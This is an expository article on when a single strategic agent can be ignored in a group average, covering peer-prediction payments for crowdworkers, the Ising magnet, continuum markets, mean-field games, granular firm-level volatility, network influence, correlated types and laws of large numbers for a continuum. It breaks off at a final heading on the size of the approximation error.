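# Mean-field approximations in large populations of strategic agents: when one agent's type can be ignored in a group average

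## What it means to ignore one agent in a group average

The mean-field approximation simplifies the study of large groups. Each member of a group faces the combined behaviour of all the others. The approximation replaces that combined behaviour with one population average, shared by everyone, and treats that average as fixed regardless of any single member's type or actions. Physicists devised it for magnets in the early twentieth century. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists have since applied it to traders, drivers and online workers, who, unlike the atoms in a magnet, choose what to do.

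Take a worker on a crowdsourcing site who labels photographs, yes or no. The client who posts the job (the requester) does not know the right answers, so she cannot pay for correct ones. She pays for agreement instead, and a worker earns a bonus on a photograph when her label matches that of a randomly chosen peer. Economists and computer scientists call schemes of this sort peer prediction, and Liu and Chen (2016), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, study how a requester who uses one can learn what bonus to offer. Suppose that the worker is right with probability p, that her peers are right with average probability q, and that they all make their mistakes independently. Two labels match when both are right or both are wrong, so her matching rate is

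pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Here q is the average over everyone in the group except the worker herself (a leave-one-out average), since she is not her own peer. It differs slightly from one worker to the next. The mean-field approximation replaces it with the average over the whole group.

Suppose one worker in a group of 100 is right 90% of the time and the other 99 are right 70% of the time. The leave-one-out average, which excludes the more accurate worker, is 0.700, and the whole-group average is 0.702. Her matching rate is 0.660 by the exact formula and 0.662 by the approximation, which uses the whole-group average. In a group of four with the same accuracies, the two averages are 0.70 and 0.75, and the approximate matching rate is 0.70, four percentage points too high. In one part of their paper, Liu and Chen assume the two averages are equal because crowds of workers are generally large.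 The approximation also treats the whole-group average as constant when the worker's accuracy changes, even though her accuracy has a weight of 1/100 in the average for the larger group.

So far the worker has an accuracy but no choices to make. Game theorists call her a strategic agent if the payoff from her choices depends on what others do and she takes this into account when choosing. In Liu and Chen's main model, each worker can try hard or not. Trying hard makes her more accurate but subtracts an amount from her payoff, which varies between workers and between tasks. That amount is her type, a characteristic the others cannot see. Her action is whether she tries hard and whether she reports the label she arrived at or flips it.

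A best response is the action that serves an agent best given what the others do. Say that effort raises a worker's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 and that the bonus is one dollar. Effort then raises her chance of a match by 0.3 × (2q − 1). If her peers average 0.8, effort is worth 18 cents to her, and she should make it whenever it costs less than that. If her peers are guessing at random, q is 0.5 and effort is worth nothing, however good she is. (Liu and Chen's payment rule also subtracts a penalty for agreement on unrelated tasks, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

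A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which everyone is making a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. If the costs of effort in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 30 cents, there is an equilibrium in which workers try hard whenever effort costs them less than 15 cents. Half of them do, which brings the average accuracy to 0.75, and that average makes effort worth exactly 15 cents. The workers are therefore responding to an average that their own choices produce. Almost every use of the approximation involves some version of this loop.

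### Three claims in one phrase

An analyst who calls one agent negligible may mean that the agent barely moves the average, that the agent barely changes decisions based on the average, or that the agent has no reason to consider their own effect. In many applications all three are true, but none of them guarantees the next.

Suppose the requester settles each photograph by majority vote, as Liu and Chen's requester does, and 1,001 workers label the same photograph, with yes counting as +1 and no as −1. If the count is 501 to 500 for yes, the average label is about +0.001. If one of the yes-voters had said no, the average would have been about −0.001. Her influence on the average, meaning the change when her action changes and everyone else's stays the same, is about 0.002 on a scale from −1 to +1, but that is enough to reverse the photograph's label. She is pivotal, meaning that her action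 changes the collective outcome given what the others do, and so is each of the other 500 who voted yes. The 1,000 labels other than hers are exactly tied. An analyst who replaces that tie with a fixed average of +0.001 makes only a small error in the average but misses that her vote decides the label.

If the count had been 600 to 401, no single voter would have been pivotal and the swap would have done no harm. Conversely, a shareholder with a tenth of the votes moves the average a good deal but does not change the outcome if the motion has 80% support.

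The claim about reasons can fail even when no threshold is involved. *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games* (Carmona and Podczeck, 2021) gives a simple example. Each of n players picks a number between 0 and 1, and each receives the average of all the picks, including her own. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the average by 1/n, so a player among 1,000 gains a thousandth. Everybody picking 0 is therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by deviating alone. Yet picking 1 is better for every player whatever the others do, because her small effect on the average is the only way her choice changes her payoff.

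Whether a player can sensibly ignore her effect on the average depends on how else her choice affects her payoff. Suppose that picking 1 directly lowers her payoff by 0.01. In a group of 1,000, she should pick 0, because picking 1 would gain her only 0.001 through the average. In a group of 50, that gain would be 0.02, so she should pick 1. The photograph worker can ignore her effect on the crowd's average in a single round, because her bonus depends on her own label and a peer's, and that effect does not change her pay.

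### Magnets, markets and games over time

The term comes from the physics of magnets. In 1907 Pierre Weiss proposed that the molecules of a ferromagnet line up with a "molecular field" that they themselves generate, in proportion to the overall magnetisation, as *Origins of the Ising model* (2025) recounts. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, restates the theory for the Ising model, a toy magnet in which every site of a lattice carries a spin of +1 or −1. A spin feels the outside field h, plus a push of strength K from each of its z neighbours. The neighbours keep flipping, and Weiss replaced their fluctuating values with their statistical averages. Every spin then faces the same steady field, and the average spin m has to satisfy

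m = tanh(h + Kzm),

where tanh is a function that converts a field of any size into an average between −1 and +1. The average appears on both sides, much as it did for the workers.

According to *Magnetism, electronic transport, and disorder in strongly correlated systems* (2026), treating each spin as if it sat alone in an effective field is harmless if one only wants the local magnetisation. The error arises when the physicist computes that field from the neighbours' averages.

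The accuracy of the mean-field approximation varies a lot. Kadanoff judges that it can be quite accurate in a large piece of matter, where enormous numbers of charged particles act on one another over long distances. Where only a few neighbours act on each spin, he expects it to be right only qualitatively. For spins in a single line, it is wrong. With two neighbours per spin (z = 2), K = 0.75 and no outside field, the equation has an unstable solution at zero and stable ones at about +0.86 and −0.86, so it predicts a magnet. The true average is zero, because heat always breaks the alignment somewhere along the line. Adding more spins does not change this, so a large population is not enough to make the approximation accurate if each member is still affected by only two others.

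Economists reached a similar simplification while addressing a problem in their own models. The theory of perfect competition assumes that no single buyer or seller affects the market, but the models had finitely many traders. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Aumann (1964) pointed out that one trader among finitely many always has some mathematical influence. He instead modeled the traders as a continuum, like the points on a line between 0 and 1. Totals then become integrals, and changing a function at one point doesn't change its integral, so no single trader affects the total. Aumann credited Milnor and Shapley with pioneering this approach in work on power indices.

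The core of a market is the set of allocations that no group of traders can improve on by trading only among themselves. Aumann's main theorem shows that with a continuum of traders, the core is exactly the set of allocations that competitive prices produce. He stressed that this is false for any finite number of traders.

Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) extended the use of a continuum of agents from markets to games in general. In a nonatomic game, the players form a continuum and no single player has positive weight. Schmeidler extended Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibrium to such games, and showed that under a restriction on the payoffs there is an equilibrium in pure strategies, where no player needs to randomise. Carmona and Podczeck note that nonatomic games have no distinction between what all players do and what all but one do, so the leave-one-out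 average equals the population average. Elections are a standard application of these games, but a continuum of voters has no single voter who can change the result, unlike the 501 to 500 vote above.

Mean-field games are much more recent and concern players whose states change over time, usually with some randomness, so in principle each player would have to track the state of every other. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, dates the name to a series of papers by Lasry and Lions from around 2005. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, say they chose it by analogy with statistical mechanics. Cardaliaguet and Delarue, in *Selected topics in mean field games*, say the aim was to make Nash equilibria easier to find when many players interact weakly.

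At about the same time, Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) independently developed a closely related method, which they called "Nash certainty equivalence", in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*. The analyst first assumes a path over time for the distribution of the whole population, then works out the best plan for a single agent who takes that path as given. If a population of agents who all follow such plans would produce the assumed path, the analyst has found an equilibrium. While the agent is choosing, her control is "formally regarded as not affecting" the population. Huang and colleagues expect the population's path to become insensitive to one agent as numbers grow, and they leave the check against large finite populations to a separate analysis at the end of the paper.

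These games go beyond the physics in that their players make choices. The Collège de France course description *medium field games* treats physical particles as the special case of players who no longer have a choice. Anyone who models traders or workers this way has to consider whether each one has reason to take its own effect on the group into account, a problem Weiss didn't face with the spins in a magnet because spins don't plan.

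### A continuum and a large finite group

Models with a continuum of agents assume that a single agent is negligible. Real groups are finite, so treating an agent as negligible in them requires a proof.

*The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2024) has an example that shows how a finite population differs from a continuum. Guests at a holiday village choose between the hotel, worth 0, and the beach, worth ½ minus the share of guests who are on the beach. With a continuum of guests, half go to the beach in equilibrium, and every guest is indifferent between the two. Suppose instead that there are n guests and each tosses a fair coin. A guest who goes to the beach adds herself to the crowd there. On average half of the other n − 1 guests join her, so the expected share on the beach is ½ + 1/(2n), and her expected payoff is −1/(2n),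 which is −0.05 with ten guests and −0.0005 with a thousand.

Her entire loss comes from her own effect on the average, which the continuum model sets to zero. She would do better to stay at the hotel, so the coin toss is only an approximate equilibrium for any finite number of guests. By tossing the coin she loses 1/(4n), which becomes negligible as n grows.

One agent can be ignored in the beach example because the beach's value changes smoothly as the crowd grows. Cardaliaguet's notes generalize this condition to payoffs that vary continuously with the distribution of actions. In a large group, adding one agent back into the average over the others shifts that distribution only slightly, so payoffs also shift only slightly. His example of a quantity that fails the condition is the largest value in the group, which a single agent can set no matter how many others there are. A majority vote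 near a tie also fails it.

Whether an agent can be ignored also depends on its weight in the average. Aumann defended the continuum of traders as an approximation to a large but finite market, just as fluid mechanics treats a fluid as continuous. He compared how an official in Washington sees an individual consumer to how a physicist sees a molecule. But he excluded markets with participants like General Motors. He thought the best model for those was probably a mixed one, with most traders as points in a continuum and a few large ones who count individually.

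## When one agent's share of an average shrinks to nothing

In a large group, the average that includes an agent is close to the average that leaves her out, and one line of algebra gives the gap exactly. Suppose that n agents have types x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Write A for the average over all n of them and B for the leave-one-out average that agent i faces. Agent i makes up 1/n of the full average and the others make up the rest, so A = xᵢ/n + (n − 1)B/n. Subtracting B from both sides gives

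A − B = (xᵢ − B)/n.

This accounts for the earlier gaps of 0.002 with 100 workers and 0.05 with four. An agent's influence on the full average follows the same rule. If a worker's accuracy rises by 0.1 and nobody else's changes, the full average rises by 0.1/n. The leave-one-out average stays the same because it excludes her.

*Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025) describes the theory of mean-field games as assuming that any one agent's influence is "infinitesimally small". An agent's influence on an average becomes that small only if two conditions hold.

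For one agent's share of the average to shrink to nothing, the types must not spread out too far as the group grows. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so including or excluding one worker changes the average by at most 1/n. Wealth has no upper limit, so one person can change the average far more. If one person in a room of 1,000 has a billion dollars and the other 999 have $50,000 each, the average is about $1.05 million with her and $50,000 without. Types don't have to be bounded, however. If they are independent draws from a single distribution with a finite mean, the largest of them divided by n still tends to zero, although the group may have to be enormous before this ratio is small if extreme values are common.

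No agent may have a dominant weight, either. If agent i has weight wᵢ, and B is the weighted average of everyone else, the gap becomes

A − B = wᵢ(xᵢ − B),

which shrinks only if her weight does. A worker who always supplies a fifth of the labels has the same influence in a pool of a thousand as in a pool of ten.

### One agent's effect and the luck of the draw

The average also varies by chance, and by much more than a typical worker shifts it. If n workers are drawn independently from a large population whose accuracies have standard deviation σ, their average accuracy has standard deviation σ/√n, while including or leaving out a typical worker shifts it by about σ/n. With σ = 0.1 and 100 workers, the average typically lands about 0.01 from the population mean, and a typical worker shifts it by about 0.001. With 10,000 workers, the two figures are 0.001 and 0.00001.

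An analyst who uses the population mean in place of the group's average therefore makes the larger error, of order 1/√n. If she has measured this particular group's accuracy, only the 1/n gap remains. A worker deciding whether her own effect on the average is worth considering also needs to look only at the 1/n gap, because the random draw of the other group members is the same whatever she does.

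For some payoffs, random variation in the peer group doesn't change the expected value. The matching rate is a linear function of the peers' average accuracy, so a group above the expected average raises a worker's rate by as much as a group equally far below it lowers her rate. Her expected matching rate therefore equals the rate at the expected average. This doesn't hold for payoffs that curve or jump.

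### Counting agents whose weights differ

Suppose that the types are independent and have the same variance σ², and that the weights add up to 1. The variance of the weighted average is σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²), or σ²Σw² for short. An equally weighted average of m independent agents has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = 1/Σw²,

and this m is the effective number of agents: the number of independent, equally weighted agents whose average would vary as much as the actual one.

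If one worker in a pool of 1,000 supplies 20% of the labels and the other 999 share the rest equally, each of the others supplies about 0.08%. The large worker adds 0.04 to Σw² and the others together add about 0.0006, so the effective number is 1/0.0406, or about 25. Recruiting more small workers barely helps if the large worker still supplies 20%, because that share alone caps the effective number at 25. With σ = 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.020, compared with 0.003 for a thousand equal workers. The 20% is invented, but real pools tend to include a few very prolific workers.

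Part of the approximation still holds here. Each small worker has a weight of 0.0008 and can ignore her own effect on the average, but she can't treat the average as a known constant because it depends on how accurate the large worker is. The large worker can't ignore her own effect or treat the average as a known constant. If she is right 90% of the time and the others average 70%, the overall average is 0.74, while the average she faces is 0.70.

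The largest weight alone gives a rough idea of the effective number. Σw² is at least the square of the largest weight and, because the weights add up to 1, at most the largest weight itself. If the largest weight is 0.2, the effective number is between 5 and 25. The effective number therefore grows without limit exactly when the largest weight tends to zero.

### Heavy tails among firms

The same arithmetic applies to business cycles. Suppose every firm's output varies independently, with a standard deviation of 12% a year. In an economy of a million equal firms, total output would vary by 12%/√1,000,000, or 0.012%. Measured GDP varies by around 1%, so economists usually attribute business cycles to shocks that hit every firm, or at least a whole sector, at once.

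Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, argued that this calculation goes wrong because firms are so unequal. Over the years he studied, the sales of the 100 largest US firms averaged 29% of GDP. In his basic model, GDP has a standard deviation of σ√Σw², where w is each firm's share of output. Using sales relative to GDP as the weights, he estimated √Σw² at 5.3% for 2008. An economy of about 350 equal firms would give the same figure, though the actual economy has millions of firms. (The comparison is rough because sales include the cost of inputs that firms buy from one another, so these weights don't add up to 1.) Multiplying 5.3% by a σ of 12% gives a volatility of 0.63%, about fifty times the figure for a million equal firms. Gabaix considered this large enough to account for business cycles once standard mechanisms amplify it.

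The largest firm's share of total output shrinks more slowly as the number of firms grows when very large firms are more common. Gabaix used a power law, in which the proportion of firms larger than x falls like 1/x^ζ, so a smaller exponent ζ means more very large firms. The largest of N firms then has a size of roughly N^(1/ζ). If ζ is above 1, total output grows in proportion to N, so the largest firm's share falls like 1/N^(1 − 1/ζ).

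Gabaix showed that GDP volatility falls at this same slow rate for exponents between 1 and 2. Above 2, it falls at the usual rate of 1/√N. At exactly 1, known as Zipf's law, it falls like 1/ln N. Going from 10,000 firms to a million cuts volatility by nine-tenths under the 1/√N rule but by only a third under 1/ln N. Gabaix cites an estimate for American firms of 1.059, give or take 0.054, which is close to Zipf's law. *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies* (Di Giovanni and Levchenko, 2012) uses firm-level shocks of this kind in a model calibrated to the world's 50 largest economies to study how a country's size and its trade affect its volatility.

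In Gabaix's basic model, firms don't respond to one another. *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008) studies firms that do. These firms invest in quality and enter and leave the market, and in a full equilibrium each firm's plan depends on the current state of all its rivals. Storing such a plan for 20 firms with 40 possible states each would take more than 20 million gigabytes of memory. The paper instead proposes an "oblivious equilibrium", in which each firm bases its decisions only on its own state and the long-run average state of the industry. Each firm therefore ignores both random fluctuations around that average and its own effect on it.

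Weintraub and colleagues proved that the mix of firms in the industry settles down as the number of firms grows, but also that this is not enough to make oblivious plans nearly optimal. A software company that paid no attention to Microsoft's current position would do badly however many small rivals it had. They therefore added a light-tail condition. Let g(x) measure how strongly firms of quality x affect profits in the industry. It is the fastest rate at which any firm's profit can change, in proportional terms, as the share of firms with that quality varies. For any tolerance ε, however small, there has to be a quality level z such that

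E[g(x) · 1{x > z}] ≤ ε

in markets of every size. Here x is the quality of a randomly chosen firm, and 1{x > z} equals 1 if that quality is above z and 0 otherwise. In words, firms of very high quality must be so rare that their expected effect on others' profits is negligible, and this must remain true as the market grows.

In one standard model of consumer demand, the condition holds if the average firm size stays bounded as the market grows. Log-normal distributions of quality satisfy it, even though they allow some very large firms. A Pareto distribution (a power law) with an exponent of 1 violates it because the mean is infinite.

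Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good approximation with a realistic number of firms. A fixed power law for firm size with an exponent of 1.059 would meet it because the mean is finite, but by Gabaix's formula, a thousandfold increase in the number of firms would reduce the largest firm's share by only about a third. In a companion paper, Weintraub and his co-authors computed error bounds for particular industries. The approximation worked in one example where the four largest firms had nearly the whole market, but in another it did poorly until there were more than a thousand firms. They attribute such differences to the nature of competition as well as to concentration, so a firm's market share is only a rough guide to whether its rivals can ignore it.

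Models with infinitely many firms need a similar light-tail condition. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010) showed in *Industry Dynamics* that the equilibria of these models approximate those of large finite markets under such a condition.

### Influence through a network

In the examples so far, an agent's weight came from how many labels she supplied or how much she sold, but it can also come from who listens to whom. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) studied people who each start with an independent, unbiased but noisy estimate of some quantity. In every round, each person replaces her estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people she listens to, possibly including her own. If opinions can travel from anyone to anyone, and the network has no rigid cycle that keeps them oscillating, everyone's estimate converges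 to the same weighted average of the starting estimates.

A person's weight in that final estimate is her influence, s. It satisfies

sᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼTⱼᵢ,

where Tⱼᵢ is the share of her attention that person j gives to person i. Being heard by influential people therefore makes a person influential. In one of their examples, Ann divides her attention equally between Bea and Cat, Bea listens only to Ann, and Cat listens only to Bea (the names are added here for readability). Ann and Bea each end up with an influence of 2/5 and Cat with 1/5.

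Golub and Jackson proved that the final estimate converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence tends to zero. The largest influence tends to zero exactly when the effective number of people grows without limit, by the bounds on Σw² above.

When attention is mutual and everyone divides it equally among her contacts, a person's influence is her number of links divided by the total for all members. Suppose that in a group of n people, one central person is in contact with all the others, who have no other contacts, and everyone also has a link to herself because she counts her own opinion. The central person then has n links and the others have two each. Her influence is n/(3n − 2), which stays above a third however large n becomes. The effective number tends to 9, so a million people would end up with an estimate about as reliable as the average of nine independent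 ones.

A small group can have the same effect as a single hub. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it pays attention to it, directly or through intermediaries. If a group's size stays bounded as the population grows, and everyone keeps giving it more than some fixed minimum of attention, its members' errors never average out.

All of this assumes that everyone starts with an estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* considers populations in which only a few people do, and finds that some networks that would aggregate every signal in Golub and Jackson's setting can fail to do so here. In the worst case, for most choices of who is informed, the final opinion reflects only one informed person's signal. Network structure alone is therefore not enough to show that no single person matters.

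### Types that move together

Large numbers also stop helping when agents' types are correlated. Blurred photographs or a badly written set of instructions can lower every worker's accuracy at once. Suppose that the accuracies of any two workers have correlation ρ, and that all workers have equal weight. The variance of the average is made up of n variance terms, each equal to σ²/n², and n(n − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ²/n². Together they come to

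σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If n agents' types each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. When ρ is positive, the second term vanishes as n grows, but the first doesn't. The average has the same variance as an average of m independent types, where m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.05 limits it to 20.

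Correlation and unequal weights compound each other. When both are present, Σw² replaces 1/n in the variance formula. The table gives the effective number for pools of different sizes.

| Workers in the pool | One worker supplies 20%, no correlation | Equal weights, ρ = 0.05 | One worker supplies 20%, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 21.5 | 16.8 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.6 | 19.6 | 11.3 |
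| 10,000 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

Beyond the first hundred or so workers, extra recruits make very little difference in any of the three cases.

Correlation also affects what an analyst should count as one agent. Gabaix assumed that a firm's percentage volatility doesn't fall as it grows. He reasoned that if Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, the new ones are subject to the same shocks as the rest of the company, so Walmart doesn't become steadier as a collection of independent shops would. Copies of one AI model could be an even more extreme case, with ρ and the effective number both close to 1.

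### Predicting an average without moving it

Correlation doesn't increase anyone's influence. In an equally weighted group of 1,000, a worker whose accuracy rises by 0.2 raises the full average by 0.0002, whatever ρ is. However, her accuracy now carries information about everyone else's. If the types are jointly normal with mean μ and a common variance, then

E[others' average | xᵢ] = μ + ρ(xᵢ − μ).

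The formula holds because each of the others has this same expected type given xᵢ, and averaging them leaves it unchanged. The size of the group doesn't appear in it. (Accuracies can't be exactly normal, since they lie between 0 and 1, but for other distributions the formula still gives the best straight-line prediction.)

Suppose the mean accuracy is 0.7 and ρ is 0.05. A worker who knows she is right 90% of the time should expect her peers to average 0.71. If ρ is 0.5, she should expect 0.80. Her expected matching rate is then 0.74, whereas using the population mean would give 0.66. An analyst who assumes the same peer average for every worker would make this eight-point error even in a group of a million.

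A worker's high accuracy is evidence that the photographs are easy or the instructions clear, so her peers are probably accurate too. But studying harder would not make the photographs any easier for them. When she decides whether to improve, she shouldn't count a rise in her peers' accuracy among the benefits of studying, unless they can see what she does and react to it.

Statistical studies can also confuse the effects. If an analyst with data on many groups of 1,000 workers regressed the group average on one member's accuracy, with ρ = 0.05, she would find a slope of about 0.051. The worker's own share in the average accounts for 0.001 of this, and correlation accounts for the rest. If she read the slope as the worker's influence, she would overstate that influence about fiftyfold.

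The same difficulty arises in testing Gabaix's idea. Large firms' growth could predict GDP growth because those firms drive GDP, or because a common shock such as an oil price rise affects both. Gabaix therefore measured each firm's growth relative to an average growth rate, weighted the differences by the firms' sales, and added them up over the 100 largest firms. This sum, which he calls the granular residual, accounts for about a third of the variation in American GDP growth. Subtracting an average removes any shock that affects all the large firms equally, but not one that hits carmakers harder than supermarkets. Gabaix therefore also tried more elaborate controls for common shocks, and reports that they confirmed the finding. This is good evidence that large firms matter, though the one-third figure depends on how well those controls work.

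### Making the average depend on the common shock

An analyst can still use a mean-field approximation when there is a common shock, by letting the average vary with the shock. Suppose each worker's accuracy is μ + C + eᵢ, where C is the same for everyone and the eᵢ are independent of one another and of C. Once C is known, only the eᵢ vary, so the group's average is close to μ + C, with a standard deviation of σ√((1 − ρ)/n). For 1,000 workers with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, that is 0.003. If C is unknown, the standard deviation is 0.023, and adding more workers barely reduces it.

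Conditioning on C also makes an agent's own type uninformative about her peers' average. A worker who already knows that the photographs are blurred learns nothing more about that average from her own accuracy. If she can't observe the shock, her own type is still evidence about it, and the prediction formula above still applies to her. An analyst therefore has to specify which agents know about the shock and when they learn of it.

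In mean-field games the shock typically unfolds over time. Liu and Firoozi (2026) explain in *Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise* that, in one widely studied class of these games, the mean field becomes the expected state of a representative agent given the history of the common noise. The analyst can no longer solve for one deterministic path of the population, because the path is random, and the equilibrium conditions become a system of stochastic equations, which are harder to solve.

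Liu and Firoozi note that a "major agent", one whose influence stays substantial however many others there are, also makes the mean field random. The worker who supplies 20% of the labels is an example. If she is right 90% of the time and the others are average, the overall average is 0.74. If she is right half the time, it is 0.66. Given her accuracy, the contribution of the other 999 varies by only about 0.0025, so the small workers can treat the average as fixed for each possible accuracy of the large worker. The large worker needs separate treatment, much as Aumann suggested for General Motors.

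A similar issue arises when the analyst knows in advance how agents differ. Cont and Hu divide a varied population into groups and give each group its own mean field. They bound the average exploitability of the resulting strategies, which is the most a player could gain by deviating alone, averaged over all players. The bound includes one error from the finite size of the groups and another from differences among the members of each group. Splitting a group can make the members of each new group more alike, but it leaves fewer of them to average over. In very large populations the finite-size error becomes negligible, and choosing the groups becomes a problem closely related to K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data points around a chosen number of centres.

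### A law of large numbers for a continuum

The law of large numbers states that the average of many independent draws is close to their expected value, μ. In a finite group, some variation always remains. Economists who model a continuum of agents want that variation to disappear, so that each agent faces risk but the population average is exactly μ. Many assumed this until two papers in 1985 showed that the usual mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

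Averaging over a continuum means integrating the types over the interval from 0 to 1, and a function must have a certain regularity, called measurability, to have an integral. When every point gets its own independent draw, the resulting function jumps about so much that it generally isn't measurable. Judd (1985), in *The law of large numbers with a continuum of IID random variables* (IID means independent and identically distributed), found that in the standard construction, even the set of outcomes for which the integral exists has no well-defined probability, so one can't say how likely the average is to equal μ.

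An ad hoc fix for Judd's problem more or less assumes that the average is right. But in *An expository note on individual risk without aggregate uncertainty* (1985), Feldman and Gilles showed that in a continuum the law of large numbers can't hold for every subgroup in certain countable families. Uhlig (1996), in *A law of large numbers for large economies*, gives a short proof of a related result. Suppose that, for some outcome, the average type over every subinterval of agents is exactly μ. A measurable function with the same average over every interval must equal that average almost everywhere, so nearly every agent has type μ and the model loses the individual risk it was supposed to contain.

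Uhlig avoided the problem by defining the continuum average as the mean-square limit of finite averages, instead of integrating types separately for each outcome. If we divide the interval into n equal pieces and pick one agent from each, the expected squared distance between their average type and μ is at most σ²/n, which tends to zero as n grows. The same calculation gives the 1/√n rule for finite groups.

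Sun instead enlarged the probability space. The space in *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension* (2006) contains more measurable sets than the usual one but still allows averaging over agents and outcomes in either order. *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty* (Sun and Zhang, 2008) explains why the enlargement is necessary. In the usual space, independent types that depend measurably on agent and outcome together must be constant for almost every agent. In the enlarged space they can vary, and independence is equivalent to every group that makes up a positive fraction of the population having, with probability one, a predictable distribution of types, which is the property economists wanted. Sun and Zhang showed that a suitably extended version of the interval from 0 to 1 can serve as the set of agents. Uhlig's proof doesn't apply to this extension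 because the new measurable sets don't all come from intervals, so averages over intervals no longer determine each agent's type.

Another option is to weaken the rules for measuring groups of agents. Ordinary probability is countably additive, which means that if a group is split into an infinite sequence of non-overlapping pieces, its size is the sum of their sizes. Feldman and Gilles noted that the law of large numbers is compatible with independence if there are countably many agents and the measure need only add up over finitely many pieces. Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2020), in *An Abstract Law of Large Numbers*, proved a more general version for bounded, independent types. With a finitely additive measure that gives no single agent positive weight, the realised average almost surely equals the average of the expected types, provided the measure makes the realised average a well-defined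 random variable.

These repairs extend to common shocks. *Conditional Exact Law of Large Numbers and Asymmetric Information Economies* (Qiao, Sun and Zhang, 2014) proves that if types are independent given the state of the whole economy, the population's distribution of types depends only on that state. This was already known for economies with finitely many states, and the paper extends it to infinitely many. It also proves that, conversely, if the distribution in every sizeable group depends only on the state, types must be independent given that state. *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Stopping* (2016) uses both the exact law and its conditional version for a continuum of agents with private signals.

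None of this affects the finite formulas, which hold without any special probability space. Uhlig suggests treating the continuum as an approximation to a large finite economy, and gives an example in which the approximation is bad. Each agent has a random income that only she can observe, but everyone knows the average. The agents agree to insure one another. Each announces her income, and if the average of the announcements matches the known average, the agents make transfers that leave everyone with that amount. If not, everyone pays a penalty slightly larger than the difference between the highest and lowest possible incomes.

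In any finite group, an agent does best to tell the truth if the others do. In a group of 1,000 people, a lie of $100 moves the announced average by 10 cents, which is enough to trigger the penalty. With a continuum of agents, one person's lie does not change the average, so she can claim to be poorer than she is and collect the extra money.

The finite contract works only because the agents compare the averages exactly. Suppose incomes range from $600 to $1,000, which makes the penalty just over $400, and the agents compare averages rounded to the nearest dollar. The $100 lie now changes the rounded figure only about one time in ten. Someone with an average income gains about $90 on average from the lie and loses about $40 in expected penalties, so lying pays in the finite group too.

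## Estimating each worker's accuracy when the group average is taken as fixed

Liu and Chen use the mean-field approximation to estimate each worker's accuracy from the labels alone. Their requester searches over many rounds for the best bonus. A larger bonus improves the labels but costs more, so she needs to know how accurate the labels are under each bonus to compare them. She knows neither the workers' accuracies nor their costs of effort.

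The labels are still informative, because accurate workers agree with one another more often. In Liu and Chen's main model, workers differ only in what effort costs them, and those costs all come from the same distribution. Averaged over the possible costs, every worker therefore has the same probability p̄ of being right under a given bonus, and two workers match with probability

p_m = p̄² + (1 − p̄)².

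The requester can measure p_m by giving the same photograph to pairs of workers. If she assumes that they do better than chance, she can then solve for their accuracy:

p̄ = ½ + ½√(2p_m − 1).

A matching rate of 0.58, for instance, implies an accuracy of 70%. (A crowd that was right only 30% of the time would match equally often, so she needs the assumption to rule that case out.) This step involves no approximation.

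Liu and Chen divide the range of possible bonuses into intervals and treat each interval as an option to test. The crowd is split at random into two groups. In some rounds the requester tries a bonus on two randomly chosen workers from each group and records whether each pair agrees. In the other rounds she offers each group the bonus that looks best so far. A worker's peers belong to her own group, but her bonus depends only on labels from the other group, so she can't raise her future bonus by slacking now. Liu and Chen prove that the requester's regret, her total shortfall compared with always offering the best bonus, grows at most roughly like T^(3/4) over T rounds, so her average shortfall per round tends to zero.

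### When workers differ in accuracy

In the last part of their paper, Liu and Chen drop the assumption that workers play an equilibrium. Each worker now has her own accuracy p under each bonus. Her matching rate p_m is still pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), but q is now the leave-one-out average for her half of the crowd. The requester can measure p_m for each worker and wants to find p, but q depends on the other workers' accuracies, which are also unknown. In a group of three, for example, the first worker's equation also contains the accuracies of the second and third. Because the unknowns are multiplied together, the requester has a system of n quadratic equations in n unknowns and can't solve any of them separately.

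Liu and Chen don't tackle this system directly, for two reasons. They found it hard to tell whether the solution is unique, and solving it with noisy matching rates, once for every bonus, would take a lot of computation. They add in a footnote that they don't claim it is impossible.

Instead they adopt the mean-field approximation as their Assumption 9, replacing every worker's q with the average accuracy p̄ of her whole group. They call this not entirely unreasonable, given how large crowds usually are.

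The assumption removes the coupling. If q is the same for everyone, averaging the matching rates over the group gives the equation from the main model again:

average of p_m = p̄² + (1 − p̄)².

The requester solves this for p̄ and puts the result into each worker's own equation, which then has only one unknown:

p = (p_m + p̄ − 1)/(2p̄ − 1).

Assumption 9 holds exactly only if all workers are equally accurate, because leaving out a worker whose accuracy differs from the group average changes that average. If all workers were equally accurate, there would be no individual differences to estimate, so the assumption is useful only as an approximation.

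### The size of the error

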